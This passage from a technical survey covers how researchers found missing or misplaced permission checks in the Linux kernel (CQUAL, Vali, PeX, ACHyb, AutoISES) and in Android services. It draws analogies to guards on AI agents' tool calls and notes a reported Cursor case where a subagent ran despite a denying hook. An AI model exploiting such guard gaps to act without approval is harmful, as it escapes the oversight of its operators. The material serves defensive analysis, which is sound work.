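| Communication between processes | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 3% |
| Total | 524 → 126 | 384 → 101 | |

A "safe" function changes a field in a protected structure for a purpose that needs no permission, such as setting up a blank record or counting how many parts of the kernel are using it. The definition of a sensitive operation is broad enough to include these changes. The researchers modified CQUAL to list the function at the end of each error path, then removed the safe functions from that list by hand. They report only 19 safe functions, but removing them eliminated about three-quarters of the errors, mostly in networking.

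The method depends on people judging each function correctly, and Jaeger and colleagues concede that some functions are not obviously safe. One entry on the list is `oom_kill_task`, which does no initialization or counting; the kernel uses it to kill a process when memory runs out. There may be a good reason to let the kernel do this without a permission check, but that is a policy decision, and because the function is on the list, the tool will no longer flag any path that ends there.

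Many of the errors came from code that checks one structure and then uses another linked to it. For example, the kernel checks a dentry, which connects a file name to an inode, and then changes the attributes of the inode. Users cannot easily alter that connection through system calls, so it is unclear whether anyone could exploit these errors.

Other errors came from work that the kernel starts by itself. When certain signals end a process, the kernel can save the process's memory in a core file. It makes a check when it creates the file but not for the later seeks and writes, each of which would be checked if a user's program made them. A background process that frees memory also reaches inodes through a global list without passing the hooks. These paths do not begin at a system call, so an analyst who listed only system calls as entry points would miss them. In an agent runtime, the counterpart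 would be a scheduled job or clean-up task that runs a tool without a model turn.

One error involved memory-mapped files, which a program can read as if they were ordinary data in its memory. LSM has a hook on each `read` call, but none on the page faults that cause the kernel to load a mapped file's contents. If a change to the policy or the file's security label revokes access after the mapping, the process can still read the file.

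The researchers showed how to reduce a search of four subsystems to a list that people could read, but did not show that Linux 2.4.9 had complete mediation. CQUAL still flagged 101 variables after the clean-up, and the researchers had not yet fully examined the errors on paths that the kernel starts itself. The paper's conclusion that the team was "able to verify complete mediation of operations on key kernel data structures" is stronger than these results support.

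They were also "somewhat surprised" to find only a couple of exploitable errors. Jaeger and colleagues explain that this was partly because the run-time tool was ready first, so the team already knew about several flaws and CQUAL found only one new exploitable flaw.

### A file looked up twice

The new flaw was the check-then-use gap in `fcntl`. When a program asks to lock a file, the kernel passes the locking function the file descriptor instead of the file it has already found, so it looks up the file again after the hook has approved it.

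The hook runs on every path to the lock, so a dominance test, which uses control flow alone and checks only that a hook ran earlier, would miss the flaw. CQUAL catches it because its types track approval for each variable. The second lookup stores its result in a new local variable, which starts as unchecked, and the function uses that variable in a sensitive operation without calling a hook on it first.

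Linux without LSM did not have this vulnerability, because its ordinary permission test came after the second lookup, while LSM's only check came before it. A developer who adds a guard to an existing agent runtime can introduce the same vulnerability by placing the guard before a second lookup that had been harmless.

There are two ways to close the gap. Edwards posted a patch that added a hook for the lock operation, and the LSM developers included the fix in later releases. Wright (2002), in *[PATCH] 2.5.3-pre3 fcntl_[gs]etlk\*, cleanup*, instead proposed passing the file that the kernel had already found to the locking function, which removes the second lookup. Wright described that lookup as unnecessary and did not mention security. Removing it is the more durable fix because the kernel must then use the same file it checked. An agent runtime can do the same by giving the executor the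 parsed call that the guard examined, instead of letting the executor parse the model's output again.

Developers who add hooks one at a time can also miss places that need them. At one stage, the kernel's hook for file locks covered two types of lock but not leases, which notify a process when another process tries to open the file. Wilcox, a kernel developer, added the missing call in *[PATCH] LSM file locking patch is bogus*, arguing that security modules should be told about this third type as well as the other two.

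### What CQUAL would not report

Even with the extra compiler checks, the tool that Zhang and colleagues ran on Linux 2.4.9 was not sound, and they explain what causes its false negatives.

The most serious source of missed violations is how CQUAL handles structure fields. Suppose a function holds a checked inode in a variable, then replaces it with an inode from a field of another structure. No hook has examined the new inode, but the field has no qualifier of its own, so CQUAL infers the one that makes the assignment legal, here `$checked`, and reports nothing. The researchers knew they could prevent this by explicitly marking every such field as unchecked, but had not yet done so when they published. They had written a script for a similar problem with explicit type conversions.

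The analysis also skipped global variables. They made up less than 2% of the protected objects, but that percentage does not measure risk. Any function can reach a global object, which makes it a likely place for an unguarded path. The background process that frees memory, for example, finds its inodes through a global variable.

CQUAL examined the twelve chosen data types in four subsystems, so it would also miss errors outside them, for instance in a device driver. The "safe" label can also hide a real flaw if the researchers applied it wrongly, or if a programmer later adds a sensitive operation to a function that already has the label.

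Reducing the false positives could create new false negatives. Jaeger and colleagues wanted CQUAL to treat an inode as checked if it came from a checked dentry, which would have removed many of the alarms in the file system. This is reasonable for dentries, because user processes cannot change which inode a dentry leads to. The same rule for file numbers would make CQUAL accept the second lookup in `fcntl`, even though a user process can change which file a number refers to. An engineer therefore has to justify the rule separately for each kind of link.

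### Vali: looking for inconsistent checks

The run-time tool, Vali, is based on the premise that the LSM developers placed most of the hooks correctly. If the kernel usually makes a certain check before an operation, a case where it doesn't is probably a mistake, so nobody has to write down in advance which checks are necessary.

Vali records four kinds of events:

- the start and end of each system call, with its arguments;
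- the start and end of each kernel function;
- each sensitive operation, with the object, its type, the field and whether the kernel read or wrote it;
- each check that a hook makes, with the object it examined.

The modified compiler inserts a call to the logger before every sensitive operation. The hooks need no extra code because a loaded security module logs each call they make to it. A kernel handles many requests at once, so each record also includes an identifier for its request. Without this identifier, a check made for one process could appear to cover another process's operation.

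The analysis then compares the checks. Let *A*(*c*) be the set of checks the kernel has made on an object by the time it performs operation *c*. An event is a system call with a particular kind of input, such as opening a file for reading. Edwards and colleagues require that if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two executions of the same operation in the same event, then

> *A*(*c*₁) = *A*(*c*₂).

The kernel must make the same checks before an operation, no matter which path leads to it. Similarly, if two lines in a function access the same field in the same way during the same event, the kernel must have made the same checks before both.

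Some differences in checks can be legitimate. For example, opening a file for writing needs different checks from opening it for reading. Vali first tests whether all the sensitive operations in a system call had the same checks. If not, it divides them by the call's inputs, then by data type, object, field and finally function, until every operation in a group has the same checks. An engineer reviews the groups and decides whether each difference makes sense.

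In a trace of the `read` system call, the kernel checked the file and its inode for permission to read. It did not check the inode of the directory containing the file, although it read one of that inode's fields. It read the field only to find out whether another process had asked to be notified of activity in the directory. Edwards and colleagues decided that permission to read the file should cover this access too. Vali can find such a discrepancy by itself, but recognising it as a false positive took knowledge of the kernel.

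### Five anomalies and the workloads behind them

The researchers applied Vali to Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM patch of December 2001. To generate log activity, they ran three copies of LMBench (a set of performance tests) and the SAINT vulnerability scanner, compiled the kernel, and used the system in some ordinary ways. They also wrote test programs whenever something looked suspicious. They studied the file system in detail and did a preliminary analysis of operations on tasks.

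Jaeger and colleagues report five significant anomalies, four of which the LSM developers fixed as bugs. The slides from UC Riverside give the number as six. The account by Edwards and colleagues contains these five:

| Operation | What was inconsistent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a process's groups | The current system call had a hook, but an older 16-bit version did not | Fixed |
| Clearing the process that receives signals about a file | A direct request to set it had a hook, but removing a lease cleared it without one | Fixed |
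| Setting that process through a TUN virtual network device | A process could name itself without the check | Fixed |
| Choosing which signal that process receives | The kernel changed the setting without the check | Fixed |
| Reading a file | Each `read` call had a hook, but reads through a memory mapping did not | Left as it was |

The older call for setting groups uses a second dispatch route, as handoffs do in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Most of the 16-bit calls convert their arguments and pass them to the current version, which contains the hook. The one for setting groups takes a list, which is more work to convert, so its programmer wrote a separate routine that never ran the hook. The kernel still accepted the old call, but the standard C library no longer used it, so normal programs would not have revealed the gap. Edwards and colleagues had to write a program in assembly language to confirm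 it.

The 2001 hook on the current version had presumably disappeared by June 2022, when Morton (2022), in *[PATCH 1/2] security*, proposed a hook for the same system call, `setgroups`, to match those on the calls for changing user and group IDs. The patch does not mention the earlier hook's history. Morton tested the new hook by adding a print statement and confirming that its output appeared when a program made the call. This shows that the hook runs on one path, but not whether another path bypasses it.

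CQUAL and Vali both found the gap in memory-mapped files. The LSM developers left the code unchanged and documented a restriction that nobody may map a file into memory if a policy needs to check every read of it. Complete mediation for reads therefore depends on the people who configure the system as well as on the kernel.

These findings depend on what the workloads exercised. LMBench runs only about 20% of the kernel's code, and Edwards and colleagues give no figure for the workloads combined. They also recorded only one system call in twenty, because the full log would have grown faster than the disk could store it. They noticed no loss of security-relevant information, since the benchmarks repeat the same calls many times, but a rare call could easily go unrecorded. If the sampling works like a random draw, a call has to occur about 45 times to have a 90% chance of being logged.

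The instrumentation itself added little overhead. A quick run of LMBench took 3 minutes 24 seconds on the instrumented kernel and 3 minutes 4 seconds on an unmodified one.

### What each tool needed from the other

Vali would probably not have found the locking flaw, because programs do not ordinarily change which file a number refers to while the kernel is locking that file. In a trace of normal activity, both lookups return the same file, so the log always shows a check on a file followed by an operation on that file. Tracing more ordinary programs would not help. A test would have to make the number refer to a different file between the two lookups, and someone would write that test only if they already suspected the flaw. CQUAL can detect the flaw without this change occurring, because the missing check on the second variable is visible in the code.

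With only the `$checked` and `$unchecked` qualifiers, CQUAL would miss the flaw in removing a lease. When a program removes a lease through `fcntl`, the general `fcntl` hook checks the file, so mediation is complete. CQUAL would then treat the file as checked and accept any operation on it, including clearing the process that receives its signals. Authorization is incomplete because that change also requires a check for permission to set the process. Vali detected the problem because the kernel made both checks when a program set the process directly, but only one when it removed a lease.

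Zhang and colleagues extended the types to cover complete authorization. They replaced the single `$checked` qualifier with one for each check and one for each necessary combination. With two checks, *C*₁ and *C*₂, the relations are:

- checked for both < checked for *C*₁ < unchecked
- checked for both < checked for *C*₂ < unchecked

A function that needs both checks accepts only objects with the combined qualifier. If the kernel has performed only *C*₁, the object has the wrong type and CQUAL reports an error.

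Someone still has to tell CQUAL which checks each operation requires, and the source code does not state this. The traces provide the missing information. Once an engineer has resolved the anomalies, Vali's groups form a list of operations with the checks that normally precede them, and the scripts can turn that list into qualifiers. Most operations need only one check and none needs more than three. Jaeger and colleagues therefore proposed using the tools in alternation:

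1. Run CQUAL with the two simple qualifiers to find objects that no hook has checked.
2. Run Vali on broad workloads, with added tests for the errors CQUAL reported, to learn which checks each operation requires.
3. Run CQUAL again with those requirements, which extends them to paths that the workloads never took.
4. Run Vali again with tests for any new errors.

When the team described these four steps, they were partly a plan, because the team was still writing the scripts to connect Vali's output to CQUAL. CQUAL attaches requirements to a whole function, but the function that modifies leases needs the additional check only when it removes one. To express this, an engineer has to insert a dummy function call by hand into the branch that removes the lease, and review it whenever the surrounding code changes.

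Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang later added a static version of the consistency comparison in *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework* (2004). They say the earlier static work verified that some hook mediates each operation, but did not determine whether the code made all the necessary checks.

If the developers forgot a check everywhere, learning the requirements from traces will miss it, even if the steps are repeated. The traces are consistent without the check, so Vali records that the operation does not need it, and CQUAL would then enforce the wrong requirement across the entire kernel. Jaeger and colleagues recognised that some checks might be missing from every run, and expected people to notice this when they reviewed the groups. Operations that no workload reached have no learned requirement, so for them CQUAL can only check whether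 some hook has run.

The same problem would arise in an agent runtime that has never sent a particular tool through its guard. Every trace would show that tool running without a check, so the omission would look normal unless another tool that performs the same operation did pass through the guard. A developer can address this with a written list of sensitive operations and the checks they require. Linux had no such list in 2002, and researchers were still finding missing LSM checks in 2019.

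## PeX and ACHyb: searching the whole Linux kernel

The tools of 2002 covered at most four subsystems, and people had to define the sensitive data. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a static analysis tool that covers the whole kernel and infers the sensitive operations from the code. ACHyb (2021) takes the same approach with a more precise analysis and adds run-time tests. Both teams analysed Linux 4.18.5, so ACHyb's results give some idea of what PeX missed.

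### How PeX infers what needs a check

By 2019 Linux had three kinds of permission check: traditional file permissions, LSM hooks and capabilities, which divide the power of the root user into 38 separate permissions, such as `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` for system administration. No document lists every function that performs such a check, or states which kernel functions need which check. PeX works out both in six steps:

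1. Build a call graph of the kernel, including its indirect calls.
2. Keep the functions that a system call can reach.
3. Start from 196 known check functions and find others that wrap them.
4. Find the functions that the kernel calls after a check, and mark them as "privileged", the paper's term for sensitive operations.
5. Remove any that appear on a list of 1,827 general library routines, such as the one that compares two strings.
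6. Search every path from a system call to each privileged function, and report any path without the expected check.

Step 2 leaves out interrupt handlers and the kernel's background threads because users cannot call them directly, so PeX would not report anything like the memory-freeing process that CQUAL flagged in 2002.

Step 3 is necessary because kernel code often calls a check through another function. For example, `ns_capable` passes the requested capability to `ns_capable_common`, which passes it to `security_capable`, where the test takes place. PeX follows the argument to find `security_capable`, then works back through the callers to find every other function that passes its own argument to it. It found 88 wrappers this way. If it missed one, it would treat code checked through that wrapper as unguarded.

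Step 4 uses dominance in reverse. Normally an analyst starts with a known sensitive operation and tests whether the guard dominates it. PeX starts with a check and treats any function as probably sensitive if the check dominates at least one call to it. Step 6 then examines all the other paths to that function. Step 4 also picks up many harmless functions that happen to run after a check, and 14,042 candidates remained even after step 5.

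PeX reports a missing check if a path has no check, an inconsistent check if it has a different check from the one expected, and a redundant check if it has the same check twice. A command for SCSI disks had two of these problems. One path to the function `sg_scsi_ioctl` tests for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and `CAP_SYS_RAWIO`, while another tests for neither. The function itself also tests for `CAP_SYS_RAWIO`, so the first path makes that test twice and the second lacks only the test for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

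### Resolving 115,000 indirect calls

With nearly every option switched on, the kernel has almost 16 million lines of code, 247,465 functions and 115,537 places where it makes an indirect call. Many of these indirect calls exist because Linux supports interchangeable parts. Each file system, for example, fills in a table called `file_operations` with pointers to its own functions for reading, writing and so on. When a program writes to a file, the kernel calls whatever function it finds in the table's `write_iter` field. That function is `ext4_file_write_iter` for the ext4 file system and `nfs_file_write` for the network file system NFS.

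The call graph should include all of these targets and as few false ones as possible. The most precise available method tracked the value of every pointer through the program but ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. An earlier kernel tool, K-Miner, avoids this by applying the method to the code behind one system call at a time. A much simpler method, type matching, assumes that a pointer may lead to any function with the same argument and result types. The functions for reading and writing a file have identical types, so type matching connects every write to the read functions too.

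KIRIN, the method Zhang, Shen and colleagues developed, relies on the tables themselves. About 95% of the kernel's indirect calls go through such a structure, and the compiled code usually records the structure's type both where the kernel fills it in and where it makes the call. KIRIN makes two passes:

- In the first pass, it records which functions the kernel stores in each field of each type of structure. The entry for (`file_operations`, `write_iter`) includes `ext4_file_write_iter` and `nfs_file_write`, but not the read functions.
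- In the second pass, it finds the structure type and field at each indirect call and looks up the matching entry.

KIRIN traces assignments to tables that the kernel fills in while running. For KIRIN to work, the team also had to rewrite `container_of`, a common kernel macro that finds a structure from the address of one of its parts, because the original macro loses the type.

They then ran the rest of PeX on call graphs from all three methods:

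| | KIRIN | Type matching | K-Miner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default kernel** | | | |
| Indirect calls resolved | 86% | 100% | 1% |
| Average targets per call | 3.6 | 10,000 | 3.6 |
| Time to resolve calls | 1 minute | 1 minute | 9,869 minutes |
| Warnings from PeX | 1,135 | 1,885 | 491 |
| Known errors found | 21 | 21 | 6 |
| **Kernel with nearly all options** | | | |
| Indirect calls resolved | 92% | 100% | Out of memory |
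| Average targets per call | 6.2 | 81,000 | None |
| Warnings from PeX | 2,088 | 5,492 | None |
| Known errors found | 36 | 19 | 0 |

K-Miner's method missed 15 of the 21 errors in the default kernel, because a pointer's target often lies outside the code behind a single system call. Type matching missed none but produced 750 more warnings. On the larger kernel, PeX with type matching had found only 19 errors when it reached the 12-hour limit, because the false connections created too many paths to search.

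This comparison favours KIRIN. The "known errors" are the 36 that PeX found with KIRIN's graph, so no other method could score higher. If one of the 750 extra warnings from type matching was a real error that KIRIN had missed, the table would not show it.

KIRIN also left 8% of the larger kernel's indirect calls unresolved, so the graph has no onward path from about 9,000 calls. The paper describes PeX's search as sound, but the search would miss any unguarded path through those calls. Even a resolved call may have an incomplete list of targets. *SoK: Multi-Layer Indirect Call Analysis in the Real World* (Du, Kemerlis and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods that, like KIRIN, add information to plain type matching. Many of the target lists were missing or empty, and compiler optimizations made all five methods unsound.

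An agent runtime has far fewer indirect calls than the kernel, but its tool registry has the same structure as `file_operations`, with functions stored under names instead of fields. An analyst could apply KIRIN's idea by listing every function that the code registers as a tool and connecting the dispatcher to all of them. The list would still omit tools that arrive from an MCP server while the program runs.

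### One symbolic link, two system calls

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file. The kernel function `vfs_readlink` copies this path to a user's program, and two system calls can reach it:

| System call | Checks before `vfs_readlink` |
|---|---|
| `readlinkat` | `security_inode_readlink` |
| `ioctl`, on the XFS file system | `security_file_ioctl`, then `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` |

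In `readlinkat`, the hook `security_inode_readlink` dominates the call to `vfs_readlink`, so PeX marks `vfs_readlink` as privileged and pairs it with that hook. It then searches backward for other paths to the function.

One of these starts at `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for commands that only some devices or file systems support. The kernel runs the general hook `security_file_ioctl` and passes the command to the file system through a pointer. XFS has a command for reading a link, and its handler calls `vfs_readlink` without running the specific hook for reading links. The security module SELinux has separate rules for reading and for `ioctl`. A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and permission for `ioctl` could therefore read the link without having permission to read it.

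Kernel developers disagreed about whether this was a flaw after Zhang (2018) raised the case on their mailing lists in *Leaking Path in XFS's ioctl interface(missing LSM check)*. Dave Chinner, an XFS developer, replied that these commands were for trusted maintenance programs, such as backup tools, which a new hook could break. Stephen Smalley, who works on SELinux, answered that the kernel should mediate any interface that user programs can reach, and that security modules exist partly to restrict trusted programs. He also asked why the hook was not inside `vfs_readlink`, since similar kernel functions contain their own hooks. A hook there would run on both paths.

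Chinner also argued that many other administrative `ioctl` commands had no LSM coverage. Morris (2018) objected that they all pass through `security_file_ioctl`. In a reply quoted by Handa (2018), Chinner said this hook is almost useless here. The hook receives the file on which the program made the call, which can be any file or directory in the file system, but the command's arguments name the link to be read. So every path has a hook, but the hook on this one checks the wrong object. A guard that approves an agent's `run_command` tool without reading the command has the same defect.

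Zhang, Shen and colleagues count this case as confirmed, but the XFS handler has no new hook in a January 2026 copy of the Linux kernel source. It still tests only for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` before it calls `vfs_readlink`.

### Thirty-six reports and fourteen confirmations

Each of PeX's 2,088 warnings is a group of warnings about one privileged function. The team reviewed them by hand to decide whether each function really gave access to something critical, and sent 36 reports to the kernel developers.

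| Kind of error | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 30 | 11 |
| Inconsistent check | 3 | 1 |
| Redundant check | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 14 |

One confirmed error was in the random number generator, which cryptographic software depends on. The kernel estimates how much unpredictable data the generator has collected, and changing that estimate is supposed to require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. PeX found that the code handling writes to input devices, such as keyboards, had a path to the function that changes the estimate without checking for that capability.

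The developers took no action on the other 22 reports. They declined to fix nine because they believed nobody could exploit them. In other cases they said PeX had inferred the wrong rule. For example, some paths run the hook `security_kernel_read_file` before the kernel reads a file, so the rule PeX inferred required the hook on every such path, including the one that loads an ordinary program. The developers replied that the hook was meant only for firmware and kernel modules. The PeX team then found other code that uses the hook for different files, but found no documentation that specified its intended use.

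The team members were not kernel developers and suspected that they had dismissed some real errors for lack of knowledge. They were willing to defend 36 warnings, and the people responsible for the code accepted 14 of them.

### ACHyb: constraints and fuzzing

*ACHyb* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from 101 public reports of access-control vulnerabilities in Linux. Some resulted from missing checks, and others from misused checks, where the kernel makes a check but uses it wrongly. ACHyb is designed to find both.

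ACHyb first identifies the permission checks, with a few minutes of human review, and then infers which functions are privileged. PeX relied on the order of calls alone, so any function that always ran after a check became a candidate. ACHyb also follows the data that connects the calls, so it listed 3,423 functions, compared with PeX's 14,042. Hu and colleagues inspected a random sample of 400 from each list and judged that 83% of ACHyb's sample and 8% of PeX's were really privileged.

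These percentages also imply that PeX missed many privileged functions. They correspond to about 2,800 truly privileged functions on ACHyb's list and 1,100 on PeX's, even though PeX's list was four times as long. PeX does not search for unguarded paths to functions it has not marked as privileged.

Next, ACHyb examines each ordinary function that calls a privileged one and lists the paths inside the caller that lead to the call. It flags any path that contains no permission check. For a path with at least one check, ACHyb collects the conditions that execution must meet to follow the path and adds the condition that every check on it returned "denied". A constraint solver then determines whether all the conditions can hold together.

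In `vfs_dedupe_file_range`, which merges duplicate data in files, one path required condition *c*₁ to be true and *c*₂ and *c*₃ to be false. With the result of the capability check stored in a variable `is_admin`, the combined constraint was:

> *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ ∧ ¬*c*₃ ∧ (`is_admin` = false)

The solver found that the kernel could reach the privileged call after the check had failed. PeX would accept this path because it tests only whether the right check came earlier. ACHyb tests the stronger property that execution reaches the operation only after an "allow". The same test on an agent runtime could catch a fault like the one in Cursor, where a subagent ran even though a hook had denied it.

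ACHyb looks for a permission check only in the immediate caller of a privileged function, because there are too many complete paths from a system call for a solver to handle. If the permission check is in a function further up the chain, ACHyb raises a false alarm. To filter out these false alarms, it inserts a run-time check just before each suspicious call and runs the kernel under a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied system calls. If the fuzzer reaches the privileged call with the permission check missing or denied, the path is feasible and ACHyb keeps the warning.

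| On Linux 4.18.5 | PeX | ACHyb |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious paths after static analysis | 2,088 | 227 |
| Final warnings | 2,088 | 76 |
| Real flaws | 14 | 22 |
| Share of warnings that were real | 0.7% | 28.9% |

An engineer would have to read about 150 of PeX's warnings to find one real flaw, but only three or four of ACHyb's. ACHyb took less than eight hours in total. PeX took more than 11 hours on the same machine, not counting the time needed to review its warnings.

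ACHyb dropped two-thirds of its suspicious paths because the fuzzer never triggered the checks inserted for them, which doesn't show that the paths were impossible or safe. The fuzzer triggered just over 30% of the inserted checks when its starting programs were chosen with the method Hu and colleagues developed, and as few as 15% with other methods. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping paths this way can cause false negatives.

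Fuzzing can do much better when the target is an existing hook. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (Efremov and Shchepetkov, 2020) used the same fuzzer with standard test suites and reached every LSM hook in the subsystems it studied. Unlike hooks, which are on paths that a developer thought of, ACHyb's inserted checks are on paths that may have been overlooked.

### What share of the missing checks PeX found

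A tool's recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. Nobody has a complete list of the missing checks in Linux 4.18.5, but PeX and ACHyb together found some of them, and PeX's relative recall is the share of those that PeX found.

ACHyb found 22 flaws, of which 19 are missing checks and three are misused checks. The 19 include all 14 that Hu and colleagues credit to PeX. The other five are new, and the kernel developers had confirmed only one of them when the paper appeared. If all five count, PeX's relative recall is 14 out of 19, or 74%. If only the confirmed one counts, it is 14 out of 15, or 93%.

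The figure of 14 seems to come from the confirmed reports in the PeX paper, because the numbers match for each kind of permission check: three for file permissions, four for capabilities and seven for LSM. Two of those reports concern redundant checks, which leave nothing unguarded, but excluding these two reports changes the result only slightly.

The 74% figure also holds PeX to a stricter standard than ACHyb, because it counts four unconfirmed finds from ACHyb but none from PeX. If every missing check that either team reported to the developers counts, PeX has 31, including one that its paper classes as both inconsistent and missing.

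| Which missing checks count | Found by PeX | Known in total | Relative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeX's 14 and all five new ones from ACHyb | 14 | 19 | 74% |
| PeX's 14 and the one confirmed new one | 14 | 15 | 93% |
| As in the first row, without redundant checks | 12 | 17 | 71% |
| As in the second row, without redundant checks | 12 | 13 | 92% |
| All that either team reported | 31 | 36 | 86% |

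Under each of these rules, PeX's true recall can only be lower, because the total contains only flaws that at least one tool found. If both tools missed *u* others, then with the first rule

> true recall = 14 / (19 + *u*) ≤ 14 / 19.

In *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran an improved version of PeX on the same kernel as the original. The original relied on a hand-compiled list of known checks. On the default kernel, the LSM part of that list omitted eight real checks and included 14 functions that were not checks. The new version finds the checks automatically, for instance by looking for code that uses the kernel's named constants for capabilities. It led to nine more reports, seven of them about missing checks, and the developers confirmed three of the nine.

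One of the three was a missing check in `base_sock_create`, which creates a socket for ISDN telephone equipment. Neither the original PeX paper nor ACHyb's list of new flaws includes it. Adding it to the totals lowers the two main figures from 74% to 70% and from 93% to 88%.

The same paper gives reason to doubt the 93%. ACHyb's one confirmed new missing check was in `_extract_crng`, part of the random number generator, but Zhou and colleagues list the developers' response to it as "ignored". Without that check, PeX would have found 14 out of 14, a relative recall of 100%, even though `base_sock_create` shows that PeX missed something.

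The value of *u* may well be large, because ACHyb follows PeX's general method and is likely to miss some of the same flaws. Estimating *u* needs other evidence. The bound also assumes that PeX's count of 14 finds is correct. Hu and colleagues searched for new flaws only among ACHyb's warnings, so they would not have counted a real flaw among PeX's other 2,000 warnings, even though dismissing that warning would leave the path open.

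### Operations that nobody guards

PeX and ACHyb both learn that a function is sensitive by seeing the kernel check permission before using it. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) places PeX in a family of tools that assume most code is correct and treat departures from the usual pattern as likely bugs. Like Vali, such tools miss an operation that no code ever guards, because there is no pattern to depart from. Suppose a kernel function has ten callers:

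| Callers that check permission first | What PeX would report |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing |
| 9 | One unguarded path |
| 1 | Nine unguarded paths |
| 0 | Nothing |

A function with only one caller is either always guarded or never guarded, so PeX can never report a missing check for it, even when the check is missing.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it rare, since developers are unlikely to forget a check on a sensitive function everywhere. They don't measure how often it happens, and neither tool could. Chinner's remark about `ioctl` commands suggests that it may be less rare for LSM. If the kernel performs an operation only through `ioctl`, the general hook always runs first and no specific hook ever runs. PeX would infer that the operation needs the general hook, find that hook on every path and report nothing.

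An incomplete list of checks has a similar effect. If the only check in front of a function is one that PeX does not recognise, PeX treats the function as unguarded and ignores callers that skip the check. Zhou and colleagues describe another case, where the kernel tests for a capability and then changes a process's timer setting by writing directly to a field. PeX looks for function calls, so it does not recognise this write as a sensitive operation or search for other places that make the same change.

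CQUAL does not have this limitation, because its users defined the sensitive data before the analysis. It would flag an unchecked use of an inode even if no kernel code ever checked an inode.

PeX's method would work well on the earlier example of the resumed run. The guard dominates the dispatcher's call to the executor, so PeX would mark the executor as sensitive and report the path from the resume routine, as long as that routine was on its list of entry points. If the runtime also had a plugin installer that never passed through the guard, PeX would miss it. A written list of sensitive operations would fix this, and is far more practical for a runtime with perhaps a few dozen tools than for a kernel with a quarter of a million functions.

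## Android services and web applications: inferring rules nobody wrote down

PeX and ACHyb had to infer which kernel operations need a check, but the checks themselves were fairly easy to recognize because Linux uses a limited set of functions for them. Android's system services and most web applications have no such set. An Android service may test a permission, a user ID or one of its own flags, and every web application has its own way of recording who is logged in. Developers seldom write down which operation needs which test, so a tool has to infer the rule before it can find a violation.

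Most of the tools infer the rule from the rest of the code, as Vali and PeX did. Others infer it from the pages an application shows to each kind of user, or take it from a catalogue of common application policies.

### AutoISES: what does this check protect?

*AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) applied the first approach to the Linux kernel and to Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. The user gives the tool the names of the check functions, 96 in Linux and 67 in Xen, and the tool infers what each one protects.

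CQUAL's rule that any field access is sensitive caused false alarms, because looking at one field of a file's record is usually not the same as reading the file. AutoISES represents an operation as a group of accesses instead. The kernel functions that read and write files have different names and different code, but they all end up using many of the same fields. For the check `security_file_permission`, the inference runs as follows:

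1. Find the top-level functions in each module that lead to a call to the check.
2. For each one, list the structure fields and global variables that the code uses after the check.
3. Keep the accesses that the lists share. For this check there were 22, including reading a file's flags and its size.
4. Search for other functions that make these accesses without the check.

In Linux 2.6.11, `read` and `write` made the check, but `readv`, which reads a file into several buffers, did not. A tool that described the operation by the functions it calls would have missed this, because `readv` performs the operation through a different function. In Linux 2.6.21.5, AutoISES found the same check missing from `splice`, which moves data between a file and a pipe.

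A function rarely makes exactly the accesses in a rule, so the tool reports a Linux function if it makes more than half of them without protection. Tan and colleagues raised the threshold to 90% for Xen, which had fewer examples to learn from. A report is an error if a user's program can reach the operation, and a warning otherwise.

| | Linux | Xen |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rules | 51 | 33 |
| Errors reported | 6 | 2 |
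| False alarms among the errors | 1 | 1 |
| Warnings inspected | 25 | 3 |
| Real violations among those warnings | 2 | 0 |
| Warnings nobody inspected | 265 | 0 |

That makes eight real violations, seven of which the developers had confirmed. Five were exploitable. The other three broke the usual pattern but gave attackers no obvious way to exploit them.

One of AutoISES's two false alarms is debatable. A Linux program can submit a file operation with one system call and collect the result with another. The kernel checks permission at submission, and AutoISES reported that the second call could carry out the operation without a check. Tan and colleagues counted this as a false alarm because a program cannot collect a result without submitting the request first. But the file's permissions can change between the two calls. The Linux developers agreed that this could allow unauthorized access,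 although they were unlikely to fix it. Under a strict reading of complete mediation, AutoISES's report was correct, because the earlier approval may be out of date, as in the resumed run.

Tan and colleagues list several reasons why AutoISES misses violations. It does not test whether the check examined the object that the operation uses, so it could not catch a flaw like the second file lookup in `fcntl`. It also ignores the order of branches, so a check on one branch can hide a missing check on another. Like PeX, it infers no rule for a check that the kernel never calls.

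### Android: several routes to the same resource

An Android app cannot read the phone's location or end a call by itself, so it asks a system service, a privileged program that runs in the background. As Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2014) describe in *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework*, the app obtains a reference to the service and calls a method on it. A message system called Binder carries the call to the service, which checks the app's permission before it does the work. Binder handles every such call, but each service checks permissions in its own code.

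This code is hard to analyse. Android 4.0.1's Java framework had 126,660 methods, and Bartel and colleagues found that standard static analysis tools failed on it. Android creates its services when the phone starts, so an analysis that follows values through the program without modelling the start-up finds no object where the service should be, and its call graph ends there. Permission names are strings that the code can pass around or assemble, so finding out which permission a check tests requires a separate analysis.

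Shao, Ott and colleagues (2016), in *Kratos*, compared the checks on different routes to the same operation. Their example is ending a phone call, for which Android's documentation requires the permission `CALL_PHONE`. They found three routes:

| Route | Check |
|---|---|
| One method named `endCall` | Caller must be part of the system |
| Another method named `endCall` | `CALL_PHONE` |
| `onReceive`, which runs when a broadcast message arrives | None |

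The first two differ, but both restrict the caller. The third is an unguarded path that starts at a different kind of entry point.

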